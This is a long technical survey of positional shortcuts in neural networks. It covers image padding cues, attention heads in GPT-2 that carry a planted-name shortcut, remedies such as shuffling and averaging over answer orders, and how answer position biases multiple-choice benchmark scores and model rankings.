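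Many of the aeroplane pictures showed a plane against a clear sky, so their padding was mostly a uniform blue. The network had an average precision of 88.1% on aeroplanes. The researchers had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing a problem. They had also compared the average relevance inside and outside the boxes that mark the objects, and by this measure the network seemed to rely little on the background of aeroplane pictures.

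The eigenvalues for the aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps. One small group of maps had high relevance along the top and bottom borders, where the padding was. This suggested that the network treated a border without structure as a sign of an aeroplane.

To test this, the researchers prepared the same photographs in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edge, cropping it to a square, or filling the missing area with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score compared with repeating the edge pixels. Noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping and much less than random plain colours. The supplement describes the order of the average changes in its text but shows their sizes only in charts.

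The result depended on the colour of a plain border, which a general drop in performance on unfamiliar images cannot explain. Such a drop might explain a lower score with noise, because the network had not been trained on images like that. On two example photographs, sky-blue padding slightly raised the score, although it did not match the sky in the picture.

In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, the researchers applied the same changes to about 4,700 photographs that were not labelled as aeroplanes. Padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The increase was larger on average for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which needed padding at the top and bottom, than for the 900 upright ones, which needed it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where relevance was concentrated at the top and bottom.

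Together, the experiments show that the network used the padding. Because they measure changes in the score, they do not establish how many classifications would change or how much of the network's accuracy depended on the border. The researchers warn that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false alarms.

### When relevance maps mislead

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of an image task, one with no watermarks, one with watermarks related to the class, and one with watermarks unrelated to it. After comparing five methods of assigning importance to features, they attribute the scores to how much a feature stands out rather than to how informative it is about the label. A bright watermark on a heatmap therefore does not establish that the watermark predicted the label in training.

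Anders and colleagues show that someone can manipulate a model so that its maps highlight arbitrary parts of an image while its predictions stay the same. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it means that a network can make correct predictions and produce a sensible-looking map without using the right features. In the aeroplane case, the evidence came from changing the padding to test a hypothesis that the maps had suggested.

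### Attention heads that commit to a label early

Researchers can also trace a shortcut through the parts of a language model that carry it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. Although the names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the misleading name in a test review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

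To find the responsible parts, the researchers used path patching, which requires three runs:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name.
2. Replace the name with a neutral one of the same length, run the model again and store its activations.
3. Return to the original review, but replace the activation of one component with its stored value.

If the replacement greatly changes the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative", that component carries the effect of the name. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last two layers. An earlier part of the network added information to the name's vector, and these heads passed that information to the position where the model gives its answer.

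Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as an early decision, where "early" means before the model has processed the whole review rather than in an early layer. Because of the causal mask, the vector for an actor's name can reflect only the words up to that name. If a head takes evidence for a label directly from that vector, the words after the name cannot affect that evidence.

The researchers tested whether this path was sufficient to produce the effect by inserting its activations while the model processed reviews with a neutral name. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11 percentage points, compared with almost 20 for the planted name itself, so the path accounts for a little over half of the effect. Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one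 point.

Head-based token attribution scores each token by how strongly the relevant attention heads attend to it and how much evidence for a label they take from it. It separated planted names from neutral ones more clearly than two established methods did. One of them, LIME, needs 3,000 runs on altered versions of a text, while head-based token attribution needs one.

These experiments tested only actors' names, and it is unclear how well the method would work for positional shortcuts, because length and order have no tokens of their own. If a classifier relied on a review's length, the evidence might be in the final token, so the method could highlight a full stop. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the final token can also accumulate information from the whole text when a model isn't using a shortcut, so a high score there would not necessarily indicate one. When researchers switch off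 some heads, others may also compensate, which can make the disabled heads seem less important than they are.

### Tests from other datasets

A common way to look for shortcuts is to test a model on a dataset from another source, but the model can still score well if that dataset contains the same shortcut. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined how well such tests work for question answering. They used five popular models trained on SQuAD and several that they trained on SQuAD themselves.

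One study measured models' reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer of a typical length or one close to words from the question. For each shortcut, it split the SQuAD test questions into those that can be answered using the shortcut and those that cannot, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. The same method works for position. Ko and colleagues trained a BERT model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, and its accuracy showed a relative drop of 86% when the answer was in a later sentence. For the model trained on all of SQuAD, the drop was 0.1%.

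Štefánik and colleagues then used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the models, one by reliance on shortcuts and one by accuracy on each test dataset. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Test dataset | Agreement with average reliance on shortcuts | Agreement with reliance on answer length |
|---|---|---|
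| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD (same source as training) | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | −0.47 |

SearchQA and Natural Questions were much worse than an ordinary test on SQuAD at identifying the models that relied least on shortcuts. With a τ of 0.09, the two rankings order roughly 45% of model pairs differently. Choosing the model with the best score on NewsQA or Natural Questions could mean choosing one that relies 23% more on shortcuts. None of the datasets ranked the models well by reliance on answer length, the cue most closely related to position. The individual values are uncertain because there were so few models.

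To find out whether the datasets shared shortcuts, the researchers trained the same model on each one and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, but 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. The model therefore relied on these shortcuts more after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA than after training on SQuAD itself. Yet TriviaQA was the best test for these shortcuts, so shared shortcuts cannot be the only reason some tests work poorly. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions also contributes.

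### Cues that nobody suspected

Splitting a test set by a shortcut requires knowing the shortcut, and Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison covers only a small number of documented cues. Interventions have the same limitation, since a reversed test for height would not reveal that a network relies on the colour of the border. Concept activation vectors also need examples of the suspected property. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that some correction methods depend on labels showing which examples contain a spurious cue, but that these labels are often unavailable.

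Accidental cues can be harder to find than cues planted by an attacker. Anders and colleagues compare them with backdoors, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to training images from several classes and changes their labels to a chosen class. The pattern has to override the real content of those images. An accidental cue usually appears alongside genuine features of its class, so it has less influence on the output and the affected images do not look out of place.

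Grouping relevance maps makes it less necessary to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes and more than a million images. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) provides tools for such analyses and uses them to repeat the study of the copyright tag. A person still has to choose how to group the maps, inspect the groups and judge whether a pattern is legitimate. For example, a group of aeroplane maps with relevance in the sky could reflect the padding or the real background, and the only way to find out which is to change one without changing the other.

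## Removing position information, and what is lost

A positional shortcut can arise only if position can affect the model's output and predicts the label, so developers can prevent one in two ways. They can remove position information, through the model's architecture or the way its inputs are prepared, or they can change the data so that position no longer predicts the label. Removing position information also prevents the model from using position legitimately. Changing the data is more selective, but it removes only the correlations that someone has thought of.

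### Full convolution on photographs

Kayhan and van Gemert tested full convolution, which applies every filter weight to every pixel, on 200 classes of ImageNet. They trained ResNets of four depths, then shifted each test photograph diagonally in 64 steps of one pixel. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the shifts, with and without a blur that reduces aliasing.

| Network | Zero padding | Full convolution | Zero padding with blur | Full convolution with blur |
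|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 |

The combination did best at every depth, as expected if border effects and aliasing are separate problems. The deepest network gained least from full convolution. Kayhan and van Gemert suggest that this network has enough filters to learn what objects look like in many locations.

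Full convolution helped most when training images were scarce. With 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 scored 31.1% with full convolution and 26.4% with ordinary zero padding, but with all the images the two were about equal. On UCF101, a fairly small collection of video clips, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch improved from 37.0% to 46.9%. A network that treats all locations alike can apply what it learns from an object in one corner to the rest of the image, so it needs fewer examples. However, a ResNet-50 took 15% longer to train on ImageNet with full convolution.

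These gains do not show that full convolution hides position. Lin and colleagues found that it left the height shortcut intact on a grey background, and Islam and colleagues found in 2021 that its wider zero padding made location easier to decode with a probe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of content near the edge.

### Other ways to fill the border

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. The detector had a blind spot, a horizontal band in which it gave a clearly visible light a score of 7%. Shifting the picture up or down restored the high score. When the researchers fed the network all zeros, they saw lines in its feature maps that began at the padded borders and spread inward with each layer. In the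 blind band, these lines raised the score for "background".

The researchers then retrained the detector with mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the nearby pixels. Average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%, counting a detection as correct only if it overlapped the true box by at least half. The researchers do not claim that traffic lights were rare in the blind band during training, so the blind spot is a position bias but not necessarily a learned shortcut.

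Alsallakh and colleagues also found that many networks apply their padding unevenly. For example, a row of 224 pixels with one zero added at each end has 226 values. A three-pixel filter that moves two pixels at a time ends on values 223 to 225, so it uses the zero on the left but not the one on the right. With 225 pixels, it uses both. Retraining five ImageNet classifiers on images of 225 by 225 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, although the extra row and column held no image content. They suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why earlier studies found so much location information in networks.

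The following table compares the main choices for a three-pixel filter.

| Border handling | Uses every pixel equally often | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | No | Feature maps shrink with every layer |
| Ordinary zero padding | No | Zeros form an artificial edge |
| Full convolution with zeros | Yes | Feature maps grow, and the frame of zeros is wider |
| Circular padding | Yes | Joins content from opposite edges |
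| Mirror padding, including the edge pixel | Yes | Slower than zeros |

Alsallakh and colleagues find no method that is best for every task. They add that zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster than the alternatives. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), zero padding is also popular because models with fixed padding, such as zeros, score better when the training and test data come from the same source. Such a comparison cannot penalise a model for using a location cue that both sets share.

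### Masks and position offsets for sequences

In a sequence model, developers can at least keep padding from accidentally revealing length by leaving it out of attention, averages and position numbers. They can check this by running the same text with different amounts of padding; the outputs should match except for rounding errors. The check is worth doing even when the mask looks correct, since Elabid and Arar found that padding changed a speech model's features despite a mask.

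Random offsets make absolute position numbers less informative. Suppose a model has 512 numbered positions and its longest text has 400 tokens. During training, the software draws a random number from 0 to 112 for each text and adds it to each of its position numbers. The first token can then have any number from 0 to 112, while the distances between tokens stay the same. The range must be the same for all texts, because if a text of 100 tokens could start anywhere it fits, up to position 412, a starting number above 112 would reveal that the text had fewer than 400 tokens.

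Even when every text's offset comes from the same range, a model can still infer a lot about length from the last word's position number, which is at most 211 for a text of 100 tokens and at least 399 for one of 400. The model can also learn to choose the twelfth word by measuring its distance from the start token. Leaving random gaps between the position numbers would obscure both cues, but it would also obscure the real distances between words. With rotary encoding, adding the same offset to every position has no effect.

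Removing position encoding altogether goes further. This was good enough for document retrieval with BERT, but such a model loses word order.

### Random placement

If position and label are independent in the training data, P(y | p) equals P(y) at every position. The accuracy of the position-only baseline then falls to the share of the most common label, and a model gains nothing from position alone.

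Small random shifts do not make position independent of class. Suppose the objects of one class always appear 20 pixels to the left of those of another class, and the two classes are equally common. If each object moves by a random distance of up to 20 pixels in either direction, the two ranges of positions overlap by half, and position alone still predicts the class correctly 75% of the time. With shifts of up to 40 pixels, it does so 62.5% of the time. To remove the correlation, developers must draw the new positions from the same distribution for both classes, regardless of where the objects were originally.

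*SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used random shifts to correct a shortcut in object tracking. The tracker follows an object through a video, starting from a small picture of it called the template. It compares the template's features with every part of a larger search region in a later frame and marks the best match. In a network without padding, the match moves with the object, so a tracker trained only on centred objects can still find them elsewhere. Deep networks such as ResNet use padding, so with the same training they can learn to favour the centre.

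The researchers trained a padded network three times, once with the target exactly in the centre, once with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, and once with shifts of up to 32. They added up the network's output maps over a test set. Without shifts, the probability near the borders fell to zero, whatever the objects looked like. Larger shifts spread the predictions out, and shifts of up to 32 pixels brought the predictions closer to the true distribution of the targets.

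A tracker based on ResNet-50 and trained without shifts scored only 0.14 on VOT2018, a tracking benchmark that measures both overlap with the target and failures to follow it. Li and colleagues call shifts of up to 64 pixels vital for training such a tracker. Their finished system scored 0.414, but it also combined features from several layers and compared them with the template in a new way, so shifts do not account for the whole gain.

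Zhang (2019), in *Deeper and Wider Siamese Networks for Real-Time Visual Tracking*, addressed the same bias by hiding position information, using new residual modules (the building blocks of a ResNet) that remove the effect of padding inside the network. On the VOT-17 benchmark, the new architectures gave two existing trackers relative improvements of about 24% and 25%. They also changed the receptive field and the step size of the filters, so this result does not isolate the effect of padding either.

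### Balanced and shuffled answers

For multiple-choice questions, developers can place the right answer equally often at each letter. The balance also has to hold within any group of questions that a model can recognise. If half the questions are arithmetic, with the answer always at A, and half are history, with the answer always at B, then A and B are right equally often overall, but a model that recognises the subject could still answer every question by position. Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to document retrieval by placing relevant passages evenly across positions.

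Shuffling the options each time a question appears in training is more thorough, because the model sees the same content under different letters. If the letters stay in their usual order down the page, neither an option's letter nor its position indicates whether it is correct. Some questions need editing first, since an option such as "both A and B" changes meaning when the other options move.

Shuffling the answer options works best from the start of training. When Mishra and colleagues took models that had learned to answer A and retrained them on shuffled options, some still followed that rule in other subjects. Shuffling also does not ensure that a model learns to solve the problem. If the right option is usually the longest, the model can learn to choose by length.

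### Averaging over orders at test time

Developers can also correct a trained model's answers by asking each question with the options in several orders and averaging the scores that each option receives. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every place once.

Suppose a model chooses the highest-scoring of four options, where each score is the sum of a content score and a position score. The right option has a content score of 1 and the others 0, while the first place adds 2. When the right option is first, it scores 3 and the others score 0. Anywhere else, it scores 1 and the first option scores 2, so the model chooses the wrong one. The model is right in only one of the four rotations of the options. But if each option's scores are averaged over all four rotations, the right option gets 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and each of the others gets 0.5,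 so the option with the highest average is correct.

The calculation works because every option receives the same total bonus for position. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will still favour the first option when someone asks a question only once. The method also multiplies the compute needed by the number of orders, and it works only when there are options to rearrange.

Averaging also cannot recover information that never affected the scores. If a model gives every option a content score of 0, all four average 0.5 and tie. Similarly, if one of the always-A models reaches the right result in its written reasoning but still selects A in every order, each option gets one vote. Averaging therefore helps only if the content of the options also affects the model's answers.

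### The case for keeping position

Position is often useful information, and removing it can make a network less accurate. In 2020, Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 with and without zero padding on two tasks in which they expected location to matter. The first was labelling every pixel by object type, where the overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. The second was saliency detection, which means marking the part of a picture that stands out most to a viewer. On one test set, the F-measure, a score lowered by both missed and falsely marked areas, was 0.78 with padding and 0.36 without. The researchers attributed the lower scores to the missing position information.

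*How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (Murase, Suganuma and Okatani, 2020) objects that removing the padding also shrinks the feature maps. In VGG16, the last maps shrink from 7 by 7 values to a single value, which would harm segmentation even if location were irrelevant.

The 2021 experiments by Islam and colleagues support this objection. They placed small photographs on a white canvas and trained a VGG-11 network to label every pixel. The overlap score was 58.6% with zero padding and 9.6% without padding. When they enlarged the unpadded feature maps to their normal size, the score without padding rose to 49.2%. Smaller maps therefore accounted for about four fifths of the drop.

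They also compared types of padding on more realistic tasks. The table shows the overlap score for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 at recognising ground textures, such as gravel or asphalt.

| Padding | Street scenes | Outermost 5% of street scenes | Ground textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.0% | 72.6% | 81.7% |
| Mirrored pixels | 73.9% | 71.9% | 85.0% |
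| None | 69.1% | 63.7% | 76.3% |

Padding with mirrored pixels instead of zeros gave a probe much less location information, yet DeepLabv3 scored only 0.1 points lower overall and 0.7 points lower near the border. Most of the benefit of padding in street scenes therefore seems to come from better processing of content near the border. For textures, whose identity does not depend on where they appear, mirrored padding did better than zero padding in all six combinations of network and dataset tested.

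The value of position can be measured more directly by giving it to the network explicitly. Murase and colleagues added two channels to medical images, containing each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. They chose images in which organs appear in similar places from patient to patient. On chest X-rays, predicting the average outline of the lungs and heart for every patient scored 0.81 on the Dice coefficient, an overlap measure that is 1 for a perfect match. This baseline uses only position and shows how informative location can be without any shortcut in the data.

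With clean images and enough training data, the extra coordinate channels made little difference to a U-Net, a standard network for medical segmentation. It scored 0.967 on chest X-rays without coordinates and between 0.960 and 0.965 with them. With coordinates, it lost less accuracy when the test images were noisy, but they helped little when the images were blurred. Coordinates also raised its score from 0.88 to 0.90 when there were only ten training images. A four-layer network improved more with coordinates, from just over 0.5 to about 0.9. Each of its outputs depends on only 7 by 7 pixels, an area too small to show which part of the chest it is in.

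The same coordinates made the U-Net less accurate on images shifted sideways. A network that relies more on location can better tolerate poor image quality, but it depends more on the organs being in their usual place. Changing the range of the coordinates adjusted this balance. Larger values helped with heavy noise but reduced accuracy on clean images.

Kayhan and van Gemert aim to remove location information, but they accept that a network should use location if it is "truly discriminative between classes". They think the difficulty is stopping networks from using accidental correlations that arise from a lack of data.

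### Where a legitimate use ends

A legitimate use of position should meet two conditions. The relation between position and label should hold where the model will be used, and the designers should be willing to accept the model's answer if they knew what it was based on. Developers can check the first condition by measuring data from that setting, but the second depends on the purpose of the task.

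An answer's position can help a model predict whether it is correct without being a valid reason to choose it. In the Ukrainian exam for judges, A was the right answer more often than D, and the same may be true of next year's exam. If so, a model that guessed A when unsure would gain a few points, but those points wouldn't reflect legal knowledge.

When a camera is fixed upright on a car, the sky usually appears above the ground in its images. Designers would accept height in the image as one piece of evidence that a grey area is sky, but not as the only evidence, because the car may drive under a concrete bridge. On a drone that tilts and turns, the sky does not reliably appear above the ground.

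News reports usually give the main facts in their opening sentences, so a program that summarises news can reasonably favour those sentences. The same program would fail on court judgments that put the decision at the end. Favouring early text is harder to justify in a search engine, even for news, because a user may ask about a detail in the last paragraph, and a report should not rank lower just because the answer comes late.

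Centred photographs are different, because photographers tend to centre dogs and cats alike. The centre helps a network find the main subject but does not indicate which animal it is. Relying on the centre is acceptable for sorting holiday pictures, where the label should describe what the photographer meant to show. It is a problem for a security camera, because people walking past do not position themselves in the middle of the frame, and for a tracker, which has to find where the object has gone.

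## What a benchmark score supports when position is informative

People usually take a high test score as evidence that a model has the ability the test is meant to measure. The argument runs:

1. The model scored high on items it had not seen in training.
2. Only a model with the intended ability would score that high on those items.
3. The model therefore has the intended ability.

The argument depends on construct validity, which a benchmark has when it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that weak links between tasks and abilities lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

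If a baseline that uses only position scores well on a benchmark, then such a score is possible without the ability being tested. The padding rule scored 100% on new bracket strings, so a score of 100% on them does not establish that a network keeps a running count.

A less accurate baseline weakens the argument without refuting it. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items, wherever the answer is, and follows the best position rule on the rest. If that rule alone scores b, the model scores S = k + (1 − k)b, so

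k = (S − b) / (1 − b).

A score of 90% then means that the model solves 87% of the items if b is 25%, 67% if b is 70%, and none if b is 90%. Even this figure may be too high, because the model may use some other shortcut on the items it seems to solve.

### Why a larger test set does not help

A score of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 test items and about 0.07 with 100,000. The larger test measures the score more precisely but gives no more information about how the model reached it.

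Suppose the intended rule and a position rule would each be right on 95% of the items in a matched test. A correct answer is then equally likely under either rule, so no number of correct answers favours one over the other. On an item that reverses the relation between position and label, the intended rule would still be right with probability 0.95, but the position rule would be right with probability only 0.05. One correct answer on such an item favours the intended rule by 19 to 1.

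If the correlation between position and the correct answer is imperfect, an ordinary test set contains some items on which the position rule fails. Accuracy on these items helps show whether a model relies on position, but the overall score averages them with the rest. If the position rule is right on 90% of the items, a model could get all of those right and only 60% of the others, and still score 96%.

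D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. In one of their examples, a standard epidemic model, infections in the early weeks grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same early growth as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so more precise counts from those weeks would not help distinguish the two. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

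The researchers found similar ambiguity in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did little to predict its score on the pixelated images. The experiment shows that models with nearly equal scores can differ in ways that appear only when conditions change. It does not show that any copy used a positional shortcut, because pixelation is not a positional change.

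D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best possible score requires the spurious cue. Their example of the latter is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture. In such cases, choosing the model with the highest score favours the shortcut. The same could happen with the Amazon reviews, where skewing the lengths raised RoBERTa's matched score.

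### Forecasts, credit and blame

Someone who only wants to know how well a model will do in use may not care how it gets its answers. The test score is a good predictor if the correlation the model relies on also holds in use. A detector that relies on silence will keep its low error rate as long as the fakes it is given come from the same software as those in the test. The prediction becomes unreliable once developers of that software leave the silence in, and nobody could tell this from the score alone.

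A strong model may also have both the ability and the shortcut, and a matched score does not show how much each contributes. A model that never uses position could score 98%, but so could one that follows a perfect position rule on 90% of the items and gets 80% of the others right. Telling these models apart requires a second test, such as the reversed one in the Red-Green experiment.

A baseline's ability to exploit a cue also doesn't show that a model uses it. The evaluation software in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) built four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and always listed the correct answer first. A baseline that always chose the first option would therefore have scored 100% on the 679 questions. Yet 10 of the 12 language models tested scored lower with this order than with a shuffled one. The models had not trained on these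 questions in this format, so there was no particular reason to expect them to follow the baseline's rule.

Models can also learn the intended task from data that contain a strong cue. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone and another on both sentences. The hypothesis-only model scored 70% and the full model scored 91%. To test whether the full model used the premise, they took 300 examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had classified correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis the same.

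The model given both the premise and the hypothesis was right on 73% of the edited examples on average, whereas a model that ignored the premise would have kept predicting the old labels. The model given both was right on only 42% when the edit changed the label from "leaves it open" to "implies", so the paper's title overstates the result a little. The cue here is the wording of the hypothesis, but the same reasoning applies to position.

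Testing a trained model on the cue alone does not answer the question either. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model may give the same answer without part of its input because it always ignored that part, or because the incomplete input is unlike its training data.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a partial-input baseline scores poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some exploitable patterns are visible only in the full input. One example would be an answer key that is balanced overall but predictable within each subject.

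A low score after a change of position is just as easy to overinterpret. The robots that scored zero on LIBERO-PRO may have recognised the object but lacked the movement to reach it, and the cases of reasoning-answer decoupling showed that some models that always answered A could still do the arithmetic.

### How reordering changes scores and rankings

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, studied how small changes to MMLU affect the ranking of 11 open language models. The changes moved models by up to eight places. In one experiment, they put every right answer at the same letter. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

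| Model | Original order | Always at A | Always at C | Always at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama2-70b | 65.4 | 56.5 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Yi-6b | 61.1 | 62.5 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

When every correct answer was placed at option A, Llama2-7b rose from last place to first. The model was the same, but its tendency to choose A now matched the answer key. Nobody had trained it on such a key, so a position bias can invalidate a comparison between models even when it is not a learned shortcut.

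The researchers also shuffled the options at random in three subjects, after removing references between options such as "both A and B". Five of the 11 models changed rank, and Yi-6b fell from third to ninth. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.564, which means that 12 of the 55 pairs of models reversed order. The paper describes its τ values as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but calculating τ from its published accuracies gives the same values on the ordinary scale from −1 to 1. With only three subjects, some of the movement is probably noise.

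In results from 2025 and 2026, the effect of shuffling answer options varies with the model and the measure. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, keeps its options in a fixed order. Shuffling them lowered the scores of all three models tested, and the share of questions that Claude 3 Haiku answered exactly right fell by 24 percentage points. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) shuffled the options of questions about photographs for three models that can read images. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but by up to 6.9 points on a single type of task. Song and colleagues found similarly small changes in overall accuracy.

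An average score can stay stable while many individual answers change. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each right answer appeared once in every position. They counted how often a model chose different content in at least one rotation. They also used Zheng and colleagues' measure of bias, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions.

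| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions with a changed choice (%) | Spread of accuracy by position (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate wherever the right answer appeared, but it still changed its choice on more than a fifth of the questions. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, the spread in its accuracy across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but it changed its choice about as often as before.

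Small gains can also shrink when researchers average over option orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) retested several trained models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the options in ten different orders. One tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 39.9% and the untuned base model 37.0%, a smaller difference than in the single-order evaluation. The two evaluations also differed in how many trained copies they included, so order may not account for all of the change.

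Option order is only one of the settings that affect a ranking. Parupudi tested the 12 open models on 3,679 questions from four benchmarks, using 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. With the usual settings, the models averaged 75%. Counting an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all six option orders lowered the average to 60%. Requiring a correct answer under every prompt format lowered it to 40%, and under every scoring method to 31%. The scoring methods either used the model's written answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the options.

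Four of the 12 models came first under at least one combination of prompt format and option order, but reordering the options changed the winner under only one of the four formats, where the margins were 7 to 27 questions. With options labelled by plain letters, gemma4-31b won in all six orders, and with digits, qwen3-14b did. None of these models had more than 70 billion parameters, and Parupudi does not claim that effects of this size carry over to the leading commercial models.

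### Questions that models can answer from the options alone

Another way to test whether a benchmark requires the intended ability is to hide the question and show the model only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 language models on three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

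The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations and found that some choices relied on superficial cues. For one question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

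More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When they tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question from its options and answering it takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The models' written explanations may not show how they reached their answers, but the explanations passed several consistency checks.

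*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used this distinction to audit 12 benchmarks. Three strong models answered each item from the options alone and guessed the missing question. The audit counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right option and their guess differed in meaning from the real question. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options, but only 6% met the criterion for a shortcut. A language model compared the guesses with the real questions, and its verdicts matched human judgements 82% of the time in a check.

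The figure of 6% may be too low. The audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so a model might sometimes have remembered a question instead of inferring it. Removing the shortcut items did not change the ranking of ten models, but removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places. On these benchmarks, writing errors therefore affected the rankings more than the shortcuts the audit could detect.

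Success from the options alone can reflect legitimate inference, because a model can use the options' content to reconstruct the question. A position-only baseline uses only letters or places, so its success cannot be explained this way. Neither study measured how much of the models' success came from position.

### What an evaluation should report

Readers can judge a score better if they also know what a position-only baseline achieves on the same test. Developers should fit this baseline on the training data and compare it with always predicting the most common label. If the items fall into recognisable groups, such as subjects, they should fit a separate baseline for each group.

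Scores grouped by the position of the right answer show where a model does well, but the questions often differ between positions. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), the model was right on 35 of 48 problems when the right answer came first and on 26 of 53 when it came third. After the researchers reordered the options of 97 problems, the highest accuracy moved from the first position to the second, but the problems in each position had also changed.

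Hanna and Feng found a similar complication in MMLU. In 37 of the 41 questions whose right answer was an option such as "all of the above", that answer was at D. When GPT-4.1 mini rated each option without seeing the others, its accuracy on questions with the answer at D was 77.4%. It rose to 82.6% when questions containing such options were excluded. The low score at D therefore came partly from the kind of question found there. Testing the same questions with the right answer in each position avoids the problem, and reports should also state how many items each score covers.

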